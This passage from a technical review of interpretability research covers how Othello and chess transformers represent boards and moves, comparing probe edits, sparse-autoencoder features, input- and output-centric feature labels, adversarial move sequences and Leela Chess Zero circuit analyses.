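| Two boards have the same legal moves, but only one has the D1–E2 line | Changes | Same | Same |
| The discs stay the same, but new rules make C0 illegal | Same | Same | Changes |

Singh and colleagues used the first comparison in their ablations, and the results suggest that the neurons respond mainly to particular lines, not to legality in general.

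Two short game records illustrate the second comparison. In tournament notation, Black can open with C4 or D3, and White can answer either with C5. Black then has a disc on C4 in one game and on D3 in the other, but the same five legal moves in both: B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. C6 and E6 are each legal along two lines after C4 but only one after D3. The best possible output is 20% on each move in both games, so a feature for the column through C5 and C4 should change between the records while the move probabilities stay the same.

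### Networks that group boards by their legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) carried out the second comparison on a large scale. They asked which distinctions a trained network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. They gave every distinct Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the copies' answers on other positions.

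If the network based what it learned on the board, its answers for two different boards would be unrelated. Vafa and colleagues scored how well it distinguished different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They scored pairs of boards with the same legal moves separately from pairs with different legal moves.

| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
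|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five architectures were more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves than boards that allowed different moves, and the difference was statistically significant for each. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves.

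This favours the move over the board pattern as a description of what the networks learn from most readily. But shared discs may explain part of the gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than boards with different ones, as the two boards above do, so a network that compared discs would also confuse them more often. The positions also all came from the first ten moves and from different routes to a single board.

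The networks retained information about the rest of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without pretraining on Othello. The legal moves do not determine which colour is ahead, so the pretrained network must have had other information about the discs. Linear probes and board edits on Othello-GPT also suggest this. Fine-tuning shows which distinctions a network picks up first in a new task, but it does not show which features cause the network's moves in the original task.

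### The same moves under different rules

For the third comparison, the network has to know more than one set of rules. *MetaOthello* provides such networks by training on mixtures of games that share a board and a vocabulary of moves. Two of its variants change the rules in different places:

- NoMidFlip keeps Othello's test for a legal move, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a bracketed line.
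- DelFlank makes a move legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and bracketed discs leave the board instead of changing colour. The starting position is different too.

In a position where C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, with none of my discs next to C0, C0 is legal in ordinary Othello. In DelFlank, C0 is illegal, and the disc on E2 instead makes the empty squares around E2 legal. A feature for "E2 is mine" would therefore need a different label in each game if it were labelled only by its effect on moves.

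The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the two games within one mixed network and compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and about 0.67 for ordinary Othello and DelFlank. They then used the directions from one game to edit the board in the other. These edits changed the network's moves nearly as well as edits with the game's own directions, even for DelFlank.

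This supports labeling the board features by the board pattern, since a direction for "E2 is mine" works across games in which that fact leads to different moves. It doesn't show that the direction is exactly the same in both games. If two directions have a similarity of 0.67, a vector along one has about two thirds of its length along the other, so a strong enough edit along one also changes the activation along the other. The researchers applied their edits at all eight layers and note that this may push the network harder than necessary.

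A record may also be possible in two games and lead to a different board in each. The best output is then an average of the two games' move probabilities, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose both games are equally likely, ordinary Othello allows five moves, NoMidFlip allows four, and three moves are legal in both. Each shared move should get $0.5/5 + 0.5/4 = 22.5\%$, each move legal only in Othello 10%, and the move legal only in NoMidFlip 12.5%. To produce these probabilities, the network needs information about which game it is playing as well as about the board.

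*MetaOthello* locates this information in the middle of the network. Adding the direction for "NoMidFlip rather than Othello" at layer 5 (counting from 1) made the network favour moves that are legal in NoMidFlip. The board features in later layers hardly changed, even on squares where the two games differ. Adding the direction at earlier or later layers had little effect.

The direction comes from the MLP in layer 4, whose output is strong for squares whose state differs between the two games and very weak for the rest. One attention head in layer 5 passes this output on, and that layer's MLP uses it. On records that fit both games, steering these components towards Othello raised the share of Othello-only legal moves, relative to NoMidFlip-only ones, from 0.48 to 0.68. Steering them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering a different head in layer 5 did not change the share.

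The feature responds to disputed squares and selects between two sets of moves. A researcher who knew only what it responds to would probably expect editing it to change the network's representation of the board, but it doesn't.

For the network trained on ordinary Othello and DelFlank, few records remain possible in both games for long. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be possible in both at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On the rare longer records that were still ambiguous, the network had largely dropped the DelFlank board. Probes at layer 5 recovered it with 67.1% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the Othello board. Adding the game direction at layer 2 shifted the moves towards DelFlank and raised the probe's accuracy to 77.4%, while adding it at layer 5 had no effect. In this network, the direction that identifies the game changes the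 board representation, so the same input-side label goes with a different effect in each network.

### What sparse autoencoders find

A probe for the state of a square favours the board-pattern interpretation because the researcher chose in advance to look for discs. Several researchers have therefore used sparse autoencoders to see which features Othello networks contain.

An early attempt in 2024 found few autoencoder units that matched board states. The researcher trained an autoencoder with 1,024 units on layer 6 of a copy of Othello-GPT. Linear probes could identify 180 of the 192 combinations of a square and a state in that layer, all except the 12 for the four central squares. Only nine of the 180 had a matching unit, defined as one that classified the state with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. The number rose to 33 after the researcher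 tried earlier layers and gave the autoencoder separate input and output weights.

Another researcher running similar experiments suggested that simple board features matter less in late layers, where the network mainly needs features like "is this move valid". Autoencoders trained on middle layers did find more simple board features. The earlier result that editing the board has no effect in the last two layers also fits this suggestion.

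An alternative explanation is the autoencoder's training, which penalises having many active units. The autoencoder may therefore learn one unit for "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" instead of two units that fire together, even if the network stores the squares separately. One unit in the 2024 experiment fired when five squares in a row were all white. A missing unit for "E2 is mine" is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

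Several units in the 2024 experiment seemed to track legality because they classified legal moves fairly well, but their activations showed that they were detecting empty squares. Every legal square is empty, and many empty squares are legal, so a unit that detects emptiness scores well on legality without any information about lines.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, followed with more than 500 autoencoders for an Othello network and introduced two measures. *Coverage* takes each fact about the board, finds the unit that classifies it best, and averages these best F1 scores:

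$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\text{unit } i \text{ above threshold } t;\ g),$$

where $G$ is the set of facts. *Board reconstruction* is more lenient. It takes all units that almost always indicate a fact when they fire, with a precision of at least 0.95, and predicts the fact if any of them is active.

Coverage and board reconstruction can give very different scores for compound units. Suppose ten units each fire in a different tenth of the positions where E2 is mine, and in no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the coverage score for "E2 is mine" is 0.18. The board reconstruction score is 1, because one of the units fires whenever E2 is mine and none fires otherwise. An autoencoder can therefore encode the whole board without having one unit for each square.

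Karvonen and colleagues found units that track discs, units that track squares where the player can legally move, and many that reflect little more than which moves appear in the game record. Both of their measures compare activations with the board, so they test only which board patterns a unit responds to. A unit would score the same even if it had no effect on the network's moves.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 UCLA thesis, measures how well units match the board at each layer of a network trained on 6-by-6 Othello. It fits a decision tree to each unit using handmade yes-or-no facts about the game. Among units that reproduce the MLP's computation, the trees described 58.1% with an F1 above 0.99 in the first layer and 1.8% in layer 5, the last. For autoencoders on the residual stream, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%.

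We would expect this decline if later features depend more on the moves they promote than on simple patterns. It would also occur if late features still tracked patterns that the handmade facts did not cover. The thesis favours something like the second explanation. Based on results from random forests, which combine many trees and can express more complicated conditions, it attributes the decline more to missing facts than to the simplicity of single trees. It also reports interventions showing that the units drive the network's predictions.

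### Input and output descriptions in language models

Language models have too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers use another model to describe each one, usually from the text that activates it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this input-centric method with two output-centric ones. One applies the model's final linear map directly to the feature's vector and lists the words that score highest. The other amplifies the feature and lists the words whose logits change most.

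They tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote neutral sentences and sentences that should activate the feature according to the description. The description passed if the second group activated the feature more. For the output test, they generated text with the feature amplified and with each of two random features amplified. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

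Input-centric descriptions did better on the input test, and output-centric descriptions did better on the output test. For neurons in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the input-centric descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the output-centric ones. For autoencoder features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2, the input-centric descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the output-centric ones. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

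Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

These features had already passed both tests, so their descriptions probably agree more often than those of features in general. In one example of the second kind, a feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

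A feature's effect on the output also helps with features that appear never to fire, since describing a feature by its inputs requires at least one input that activates it. The researchers sampled 1,850 such features and built prompts from the words each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLPs.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked which features are useful for steering a model's text towards a chosen concept. They gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the words that activate the feature match the words its vector promotes, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those words.

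Features in the early layers of Gemma 2 mostly had high input scores, and those in later layers had high output scores, but few had both. One feature in layer 8, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the topic, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

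Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and tested the rest on a steering benchmark. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for autoencoder features. Part of that improvement came from rerunning the benchmark, since their results were higher than the published ones even without filtering.

| Layer of Gemma 2 (9B) | Published score | Their run, unfiltered | Their run, output score at least 0.1 |
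|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 over the paper's own unfiltered run, which is less than the headline gain. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

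### Choosing a label

The antecedent-side label is better for finding out what information the network has. In Othello-GPT's last two layers, probes still find the board, although editing it there doesn't change the moves. A consequent-side label would have no effect on the moves to describe, but "E2 is mine" describes these features correctly. L1N421's two labels carry different amounts of information. Its firing is reliable evidence that the opponent has just played A4, but concluding that B4 and C4 are theirs would be wrong in seven of the 44 games.

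Describing a feature by its board pattern is also better when one pattern affects several outputs. The earlier edit that made D5 black changed the legality of three moves. The same edit affects other moves in other positions, and in DelFlank its effects would follow a different rule. A list of these effects would be long and would still omit what they have in common, the disc on D5.

When different board patterns have the same effect, a label that names the effect is shorter and more informative than one that lists the patterns. In a three-layer network trained on 6-by-6 Othello, two features respond to lines that make the corner A1 a legal move, one for each edge that meets there. Both feed a later feature that is active on boards where A1 is legal, whichever line is responsible. "A1 is legal" describes this later feature better than a list of lines, for the same reason that proportionality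 favours a legality feature as the cause of the move. This description is based on the network's weights and activations, so an intervention is still needed to confirm that the feature affects the move.

A label can also overstate the range of positions in which a neuron fires. Many neurons in the full-size Othello-GPT respond to several of a square's lines but not to all of them. Labeling such a neuron "C0 is legal" describes its effect correctly but wrongly implies that it fires whenever C0 is legal. A researcher can check whether the neuron fires in positions where C0 is legal only along the other lines.

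The consequent-side label is again the better guide to what an intervention will do. Suppose a researcher forces L1N421 to fire in a position where A4 is empty and legal. Someone who labelled the neuron "the opponent has just played A4" might expect the network to treat A4 as occupied and stop predicting it. Judging by the neuron's output weights, however, B4, C4 and D4 would shift towards "theirs", which would change the moves that depend on those squares. Nobody has reported this experiment on L1N421. The same difference has been tested on the "primary" and "hair" features in Gemma 2, where only the output score predicted which one could steer the text.

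A feature needs both labels when it responds to a condition but pushes the output the other way. For example, some last-layer neurons in Othello-GPT lower the logits of legal moves. The 6-by-6 network has a similar feature for A1. It fires when A1 is legal, but its vector points almost exactly against the A1 logit. It does not fire when the network predicts the final move of the game.

The feature's silence on the last move is hard to explain from the input side, because A1 can be legal then as on any other move. It makes sense if the feature evens out the probabilities of the legal moves, since the last move has no alternatives to balance. On a consumer-based theory, the feature would represent something like "A1 is legal and its logit is too high", because lowering the logit improves the prediction only in that case. A researcher could test this by raising or lowering the A1 logit just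 before the last layer and checking whether the feature's activation follows. If someone trusted the label "A1 is legal" and amplified the feature to encourage the move, the move would become less likely.

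## Do the results hold for chess models?

The board edits in Othello-GPT changed the network's moves as the rules of Othello require. Chess is a harder case. A square has 13 possible states instead of three, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Whether a move is legal depends on how the piece moves, whether other pieces block it, and whether the move would leave the player's own king under attack. Most chess networks also learn from games in which people or engines try to win, so their output reflects which moves are good as well as which are legal.

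### Board edits in chess

Adam Karvonen extended the Othello experiments to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained language models on game records split into single characters. The larger, 16-layer model chose a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could read the piece positions from its activations. Karvonen edited this internal board. He also edited the model's skill level, which improved its win rate.

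In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) report nearly 500,000 interventions on a network they trained on 94 million games from the chess site Lichess. The network has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Its top choice is legal 99.9% of the time, and most of its errors come just after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the game records. Each move is written as a start square and an end square, such as e2e4, with a separate token for each square, so the network chooses which piece to move before it chooses where to move it.

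Each edit removes the piece that the network was about to move:

1. Run the network on a game record and note the square it ranks first, for example c1, where White has a bishop.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for "white bishop on c1" from the stream, scaled to half the length of the normalised stream.
3. Add up the probability that the output gives to tokens that are legal on the board without the bishop.

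With $G_B$ for the tokens that are legal on board $B$ and $y_v$ for the probability of token $v$, the measure is

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v.$$

After edits with the linear probe, the network put an average of 88.8% of its probability on legal tokens. The baseline, the unedited network scored against the same altered boards, is 41.0%. The unedited network usually puts about 60% of its probability on the piece it is most likely to move, and all of that becomes illegal when the piece is removed. On the real boards it puts 99.7% on legal tokens, so the edits closed about four fifths of the gap. Adding random vectors of the same length left the top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors.

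This measure is easier to satisfy than the error count for Othello. Removing a chess piece mainly takes moves away, so an edit that only lowered the logit of c1 would score close to 100% without using the rules. The results for different layers make this explanation unlikely. A vector that acted directly on the logit should work at least as well near the output, but edits worked best from layer 3 to layer 7 and became less successful in later layers. Edits to the input vectors or to layer 1 had little effect. The probe was most accurate at layers 7 and 8, so in chess, as in Othello-GPT, the best layer for reading the board is not the best layer for editing it.

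In one example, Davis and colleagues moved pieces instead of only removing them. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They then edited the network's internal board to move two black pawns, one from d5 back to d7 and the other from e7 to e5. On that board the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The edited network gave almost no probability to moving it and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. If they had only removed the d5 pawn, the e4 pawn could still have advanced, so the result should depend on the new pawn on e5, though this is only one position.

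Edits built from sparse autoencoders scored about 41%. This is practically the score of the unedited network, so the edits did almost nothing, although the figure is often quoted as a success rate. The researchers made the edits in two ways, by training a probe on the autoencoder's units and by taking the difference between average unit activations with and without a given piece. The probes on the units classified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the stream itself. Davis and colleagues blame the autoencoder's training, which does nothing to keep pieces and squares apart. The number of active units fits this explanation, since about 14 were active at a time, on average, and a chess board holds up to 32 pieces, so one unit per piece was impossible. Because the linear probe's edits worked on the same network, the failure is evidence about these autoencoders and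 doesn't show that the network ignores the board.

### Playing legal moves to force an illegal reply

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached a very different conclusion about probed boards. They trained 24 networks with 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contain 500,000 to 10 million random legal games each, and the other three contain up to 16 million games each, played by people or engines. The objectives are ordinary next-token prediction, prediction of equal probability for all legal tokens, and each of these combined with a linear board probe trained together with the network.

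They call a network sound if its reply is legal after every legal record. To look for counterexamples, an attacker plays White and always makes legal moves, while the network replies for Black with its top choice. The attack succeeds when a reply is illegal, and wrongly ending the game counts as illegal too. Each network played 1,000 games against each attacker, continuing from the first ten moves of games in its training data. (Here each player's turn counts as one move.)

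The attackers differ in how they choose among White's legal moves. The strongest one looks one move ahead and picks the move after which the network gives the most probability to some illegal reply. The one that matters here targets the probe. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the probe's error on the true board after record $s$ and move $a$, it plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}} \mathcal{L}_B(s, a).$$

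If the network computed its replies from the board that the probe reads, a badly wrong board should lead to illegal replies. The table shows the results for the network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games.

| White plays | Any failure | Illegal move | Wrong end of game | Average length after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move that most invites an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 51.5 |
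| The move that most misleads the probe | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 43.9 |
| The move the network finds least probable | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 96.7 |
| A random move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 |
| The network's own preferred move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 46.7 |

Misleading the probe caused fewer failures than playing at random. The same was true of all 12 networks trained on random games, so Balogh and Jelasity infer that the link between the probed board and the reply is weak.

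They give three further reasons. The first comes from gradients at the last layer, where their probe reads the stream. For each position, they computed how the stream would have to change to reduce the probe's error, and how it would have to change to reduce the error in predicting the next token. They measured the cosine distance between these two gradients, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so perpendicular gradients have a distance of 1. The averages for the 24 networks lie between 0.966 and 1.000, which suggests that the probe and the move predictor use separate parts of the stream.

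They also checked whether the illegal moves that the attack on the probe had produced were legal on the board that the probe decoded, as they should be if the network had moved legally on a mistaken board. In the networks trained on 8 million or more games, only 2% to 19% of them were. (The paper defines this proportion in two opposite ways, and only this one fits its conclusion.) They also trained the probe together with the network, which made the probe almost perfect but hardly improved the legality of the moves.

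According to the abstract, the extracted boards have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". The claim in the body of the paper is more cautious, that the causal connection is limited.

### How strong is the evidence against a causal role?

None of these experiments changes the network's activations. The attacks act through the game record, so they cannot isolate the effect of the board features. The attack on the probe also maximises the probe's total error over all 64 squares. For example, it might make the probe misplace a rook on a8 when the network is about to push a pawn on the other side of the board. That move would stay legal even if the network computed it entirely from the mistaken board.

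The attack's total also understates its effect. When White plays at random, the illegal moves and wrong endings in the table add up to far less than all the failures. The rest presumably come from games that ran past 150 moves, the longest in the training data, because Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly break down at that point. If we count only illegal moves, misleading the probe did better than random play in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. In the table, its illegal-move rate was 13.4%, against 9.3% for random play, and its games were less than half as long. This greatly weakens the argument based on the comparison with random play, but it doesn't establish a causal role either, because a confusing position may independently lead to a wrong board in the probe and a wrong move in the network.

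The gradient result is what we would expect at the last layer, even in a network that depends on its board. Take an invented network in which $b$ is 1 if a piece on e5 blocks White's pawn on e4, and 0 otherwise. A middle layer reads $b$, computes that the pawn can advance, $m = 1 - b$, and writes $m$ along a new direction. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the stream after the last layer is

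$$x = b\,e_1 + m\,e_2 + r, \qquad z_{\text{advance}} = 10\,(e_2 \cdot x),$$

where $r$ is everything else. A probe for the blocking piece reads $e_1$ and the move predictor reads $e_2$, so the gradients are perpendicular and the cosine distance is 1. Changing $b$ from 0 to 1 before the middle layer lowers the logit from 10 to 0, while changing the part along $e_1$ after the last layer does nothing. The network has a causal board feature that leaves a copy behind, and the gradients describe the copy.

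A gradient also measures the effect of a very small change, so it may miss the effect of moving a piece. The probe's gradient comes mostly from the squares it gets wrong, since squares it classifies confidently contribute almost nothing. When a probe is nearly perfect, the direction of the small gradient that remains has little to do with how the network stores the board. Three of the networks with jointly trained probes and essentially perfect accuracy have an average distance of 1.000. Averaging can also hide dependence, because cosine similarities of 0.5 in half of the positions and −0.5 in the other half would also give an average distance of 1.

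An illegal move that is also illegal on the probed board shows that the board was not enough to produce a legal move, though the board may still have been one of the causes. A network may have the right board and still break the rules, for example by moving a piece while its king is in check from elsewhere. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type, and in all their networks two of the most common were moving a piece that could not move and miscellaneous violations such as jumping over other pieces. They note that only two of their seven types, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board.

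The jointly trained probe has a similar limitation. It trains the network to represent the board after the last layer, where no later layer can compute moves from it. The network can do this in directions that the move predictor doesn't use, so its moves may not be legal any more often.

### What edits to the middle layers would add

The obvious experiment is to train probes on every layer of the same 24 networks, which Balogh and Jelasity have made public, and repeat the edits of Davis and colleagues. If the networks compute moves from the board, edits in the middle layers should remove and add the right moves, and edits after the last layer should have much less effect. If edits fail at every layer, even when repeated across several layers, that would be good evidence that the board has no causal role.

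Ablation would test whether the board features are necessary. The experiment would use positions in which only a black piece on e5 stops White's pawn on e4 from advancing. It would remove the information about e5 from the middle layers and check whether the network starts to advance the pawn anyway. One control would remove the information about another occupied square that doesn't affect the pawn, and a second would remove random directions.

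The games in which the attacks led to illegal moves could be used for a third test. A researcher could select those where a middle-layer probe decodes a wrong board, edit the network's activations to represent the correct board, and count how many of the illegal moves disappear. This would measure how many errors come from the network's representation of the board and how many from the rules it applies to that board, which the attacks alone can't separate.

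### Strong networks that receive the board directly

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose networks learn from games they play against themselves. The engine normally combines a network's output with a search through possible continuations, but the network also plays well without search. Its transformer receives the position as 64 tokens, one per square, so it does not have to reconstruct the board from a game record. It outputs a distribution over only the legal moves, so the causal question is which features make it prefer one legal move to another.

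Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a 15-layer chess transformer. They approximated each attention and MLP layer with a dictionary of 16,384 sparse features, about 30 of which were active on each square. To find which features affected a move, they removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and recorded how the move's probability changed. They then measured how later features changed when they removed one of the important features.

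Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave the mate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. Such failures are rare, since this version solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. One feature in the first layer is active on squares where White has a pawn. Removing this feature at g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% the network gives when the pawn is actually missing from the board. The pawn plays no part in the mate, so the feature affects the choice of move without affecting whether the mate is possible.

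In another test, the researchers predicted a specific change. White's queen can mate on h7 because Black's rook on f7 does not guard that square. A feature for squares that an opposing rook guards along a row was active on g7, where Black has a knight. The researchers copied the feature's value from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, and the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Three later features for attacks around the king dropped to zero. This is hard to explain as general damage, because a guarded pawn should have the same effect.

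Other parts of the account are weaker. Lin and colleagues attribute the network's hesitation to an exaggerated concern with defence, but their direct tests of that explanation moved probabilities by only 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with a gain of about 62 points from removing the pawn feature. When they cut three features' connections from the square of the bishop that protects the queen on h7, the probability of the mate fell only to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice the features' contributions, which reverses the contributions instead of removing them. They justify this by arguing that similar features in other layers contribute to the same effect, but the larger drop may also result from putting the network in a state it never enters in ordinary play.

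The broader measurements cover many positions. For each position, the researchers took the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves. On average, 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both, and the overlap was 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. Different moves therefore depend on largely different features, although the dictionaries only approximate the network and the results come from a single version of it.

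### A correct move that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether a network that computes the right move will play it. They also used a 15-layer Leela network. To see which move ranked highest at each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the final policy head, which turns activations into move probabilities. In many chess puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

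The network might find the right answer to a forgotten puzzle at an intermediate layer by luck. To check, they repeated tests that Jenner and colleagues had developed. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and that an attention head passes this information back to the square of the first move. This mechanism still works in forgotten puzzles. In one puzzle, removing a single connection between two squares lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, the corresponding connection mattered more than the head's other 4,095 combined.

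The look-ahead features therefore influence the distribution but do not determine which move the network plays, because something else outweighs them. A researcher who recorded only the top move would usually see no effect from removing the look-ahead connection in a forgotten puzzle, since another move ranked first both before and after.

The override happens mostly in the last layer. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after that layer's attention heads, so only its MLP could have displaced it. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they calculated a direction in the residual stream that reduces the weight given to the opponent's threats. Adding it after layer 13 recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles, while random directions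 helped much less.

The intervention shows that the preference affects the choice, but 71.7% probably overstates how often it overrides a move the network has already worked out. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same intervention solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These make up roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles, calculated from the published percentages. The network also failed 129 puzzles that it had solved without the intervention. Since puzzles reward sacrifices, pushing the network towards aggressive play should help it solve some of them whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements the preference.

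### Why do the chess studies disagree?

The Leela results show that features influence the moves of a strong chess network, but they can't resolve the disagreement about networks trained on game records, because Leela receives the board as input. The two studies that disagree are easier to compare with each other, since their networks have the same depth and width and use the same move notation.

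| | Davis and colleagues | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 94 million, by people | 0.5 to 16 million, random or by people or engines |
| Layer | All layers, with the best edits at 3 to 7 | The last layer |
| Test | Changes to the stream | Attacks through the game record, gradients, comparison of boards |
| Positions | The first 17 or so moves of ordinary games | From move 10 to beyond move 150, many of them unusual |

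Architecture is a poor explanation for the results, because Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with a different transformer design, LLaMA, and the pattern of attack results was much the same.

Training data clearly affects whether a network's moves are legal. Against the network trained on 16 million human games by next-token prediction, the strongest attack succeeded in about 39% of games with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. Such a network may make legal moves partly because it stays in the kind of position it has seen. There is less evidence that training data changes the role of the probed board. The gradients were nearly perpendicular for every data set, and both studies included networks trained on Lichess games. Davis and colleagues used about six times as many games, though, and a network may need that many to compute its moves from the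 board reliably.

The range of positions may also matter. Edits that work during the first 17 moves do not show that the network uses its board at move 100. Balogh and Jelasity's probes also got worse at locating pieces as games went on. Running the edits on later positions and on positions from the attacks would test this without training a new network.

The layer is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Davis and colleagues used one network and one kind of edit, and found that the effect weakened after layer 7, although the probe still classified about 94% of squares correctly at layer 12. Balogh and Jelasity tested the board features only at the last layer, where the edits in chess models and Othello-GPT give the least reason to expect an effect.
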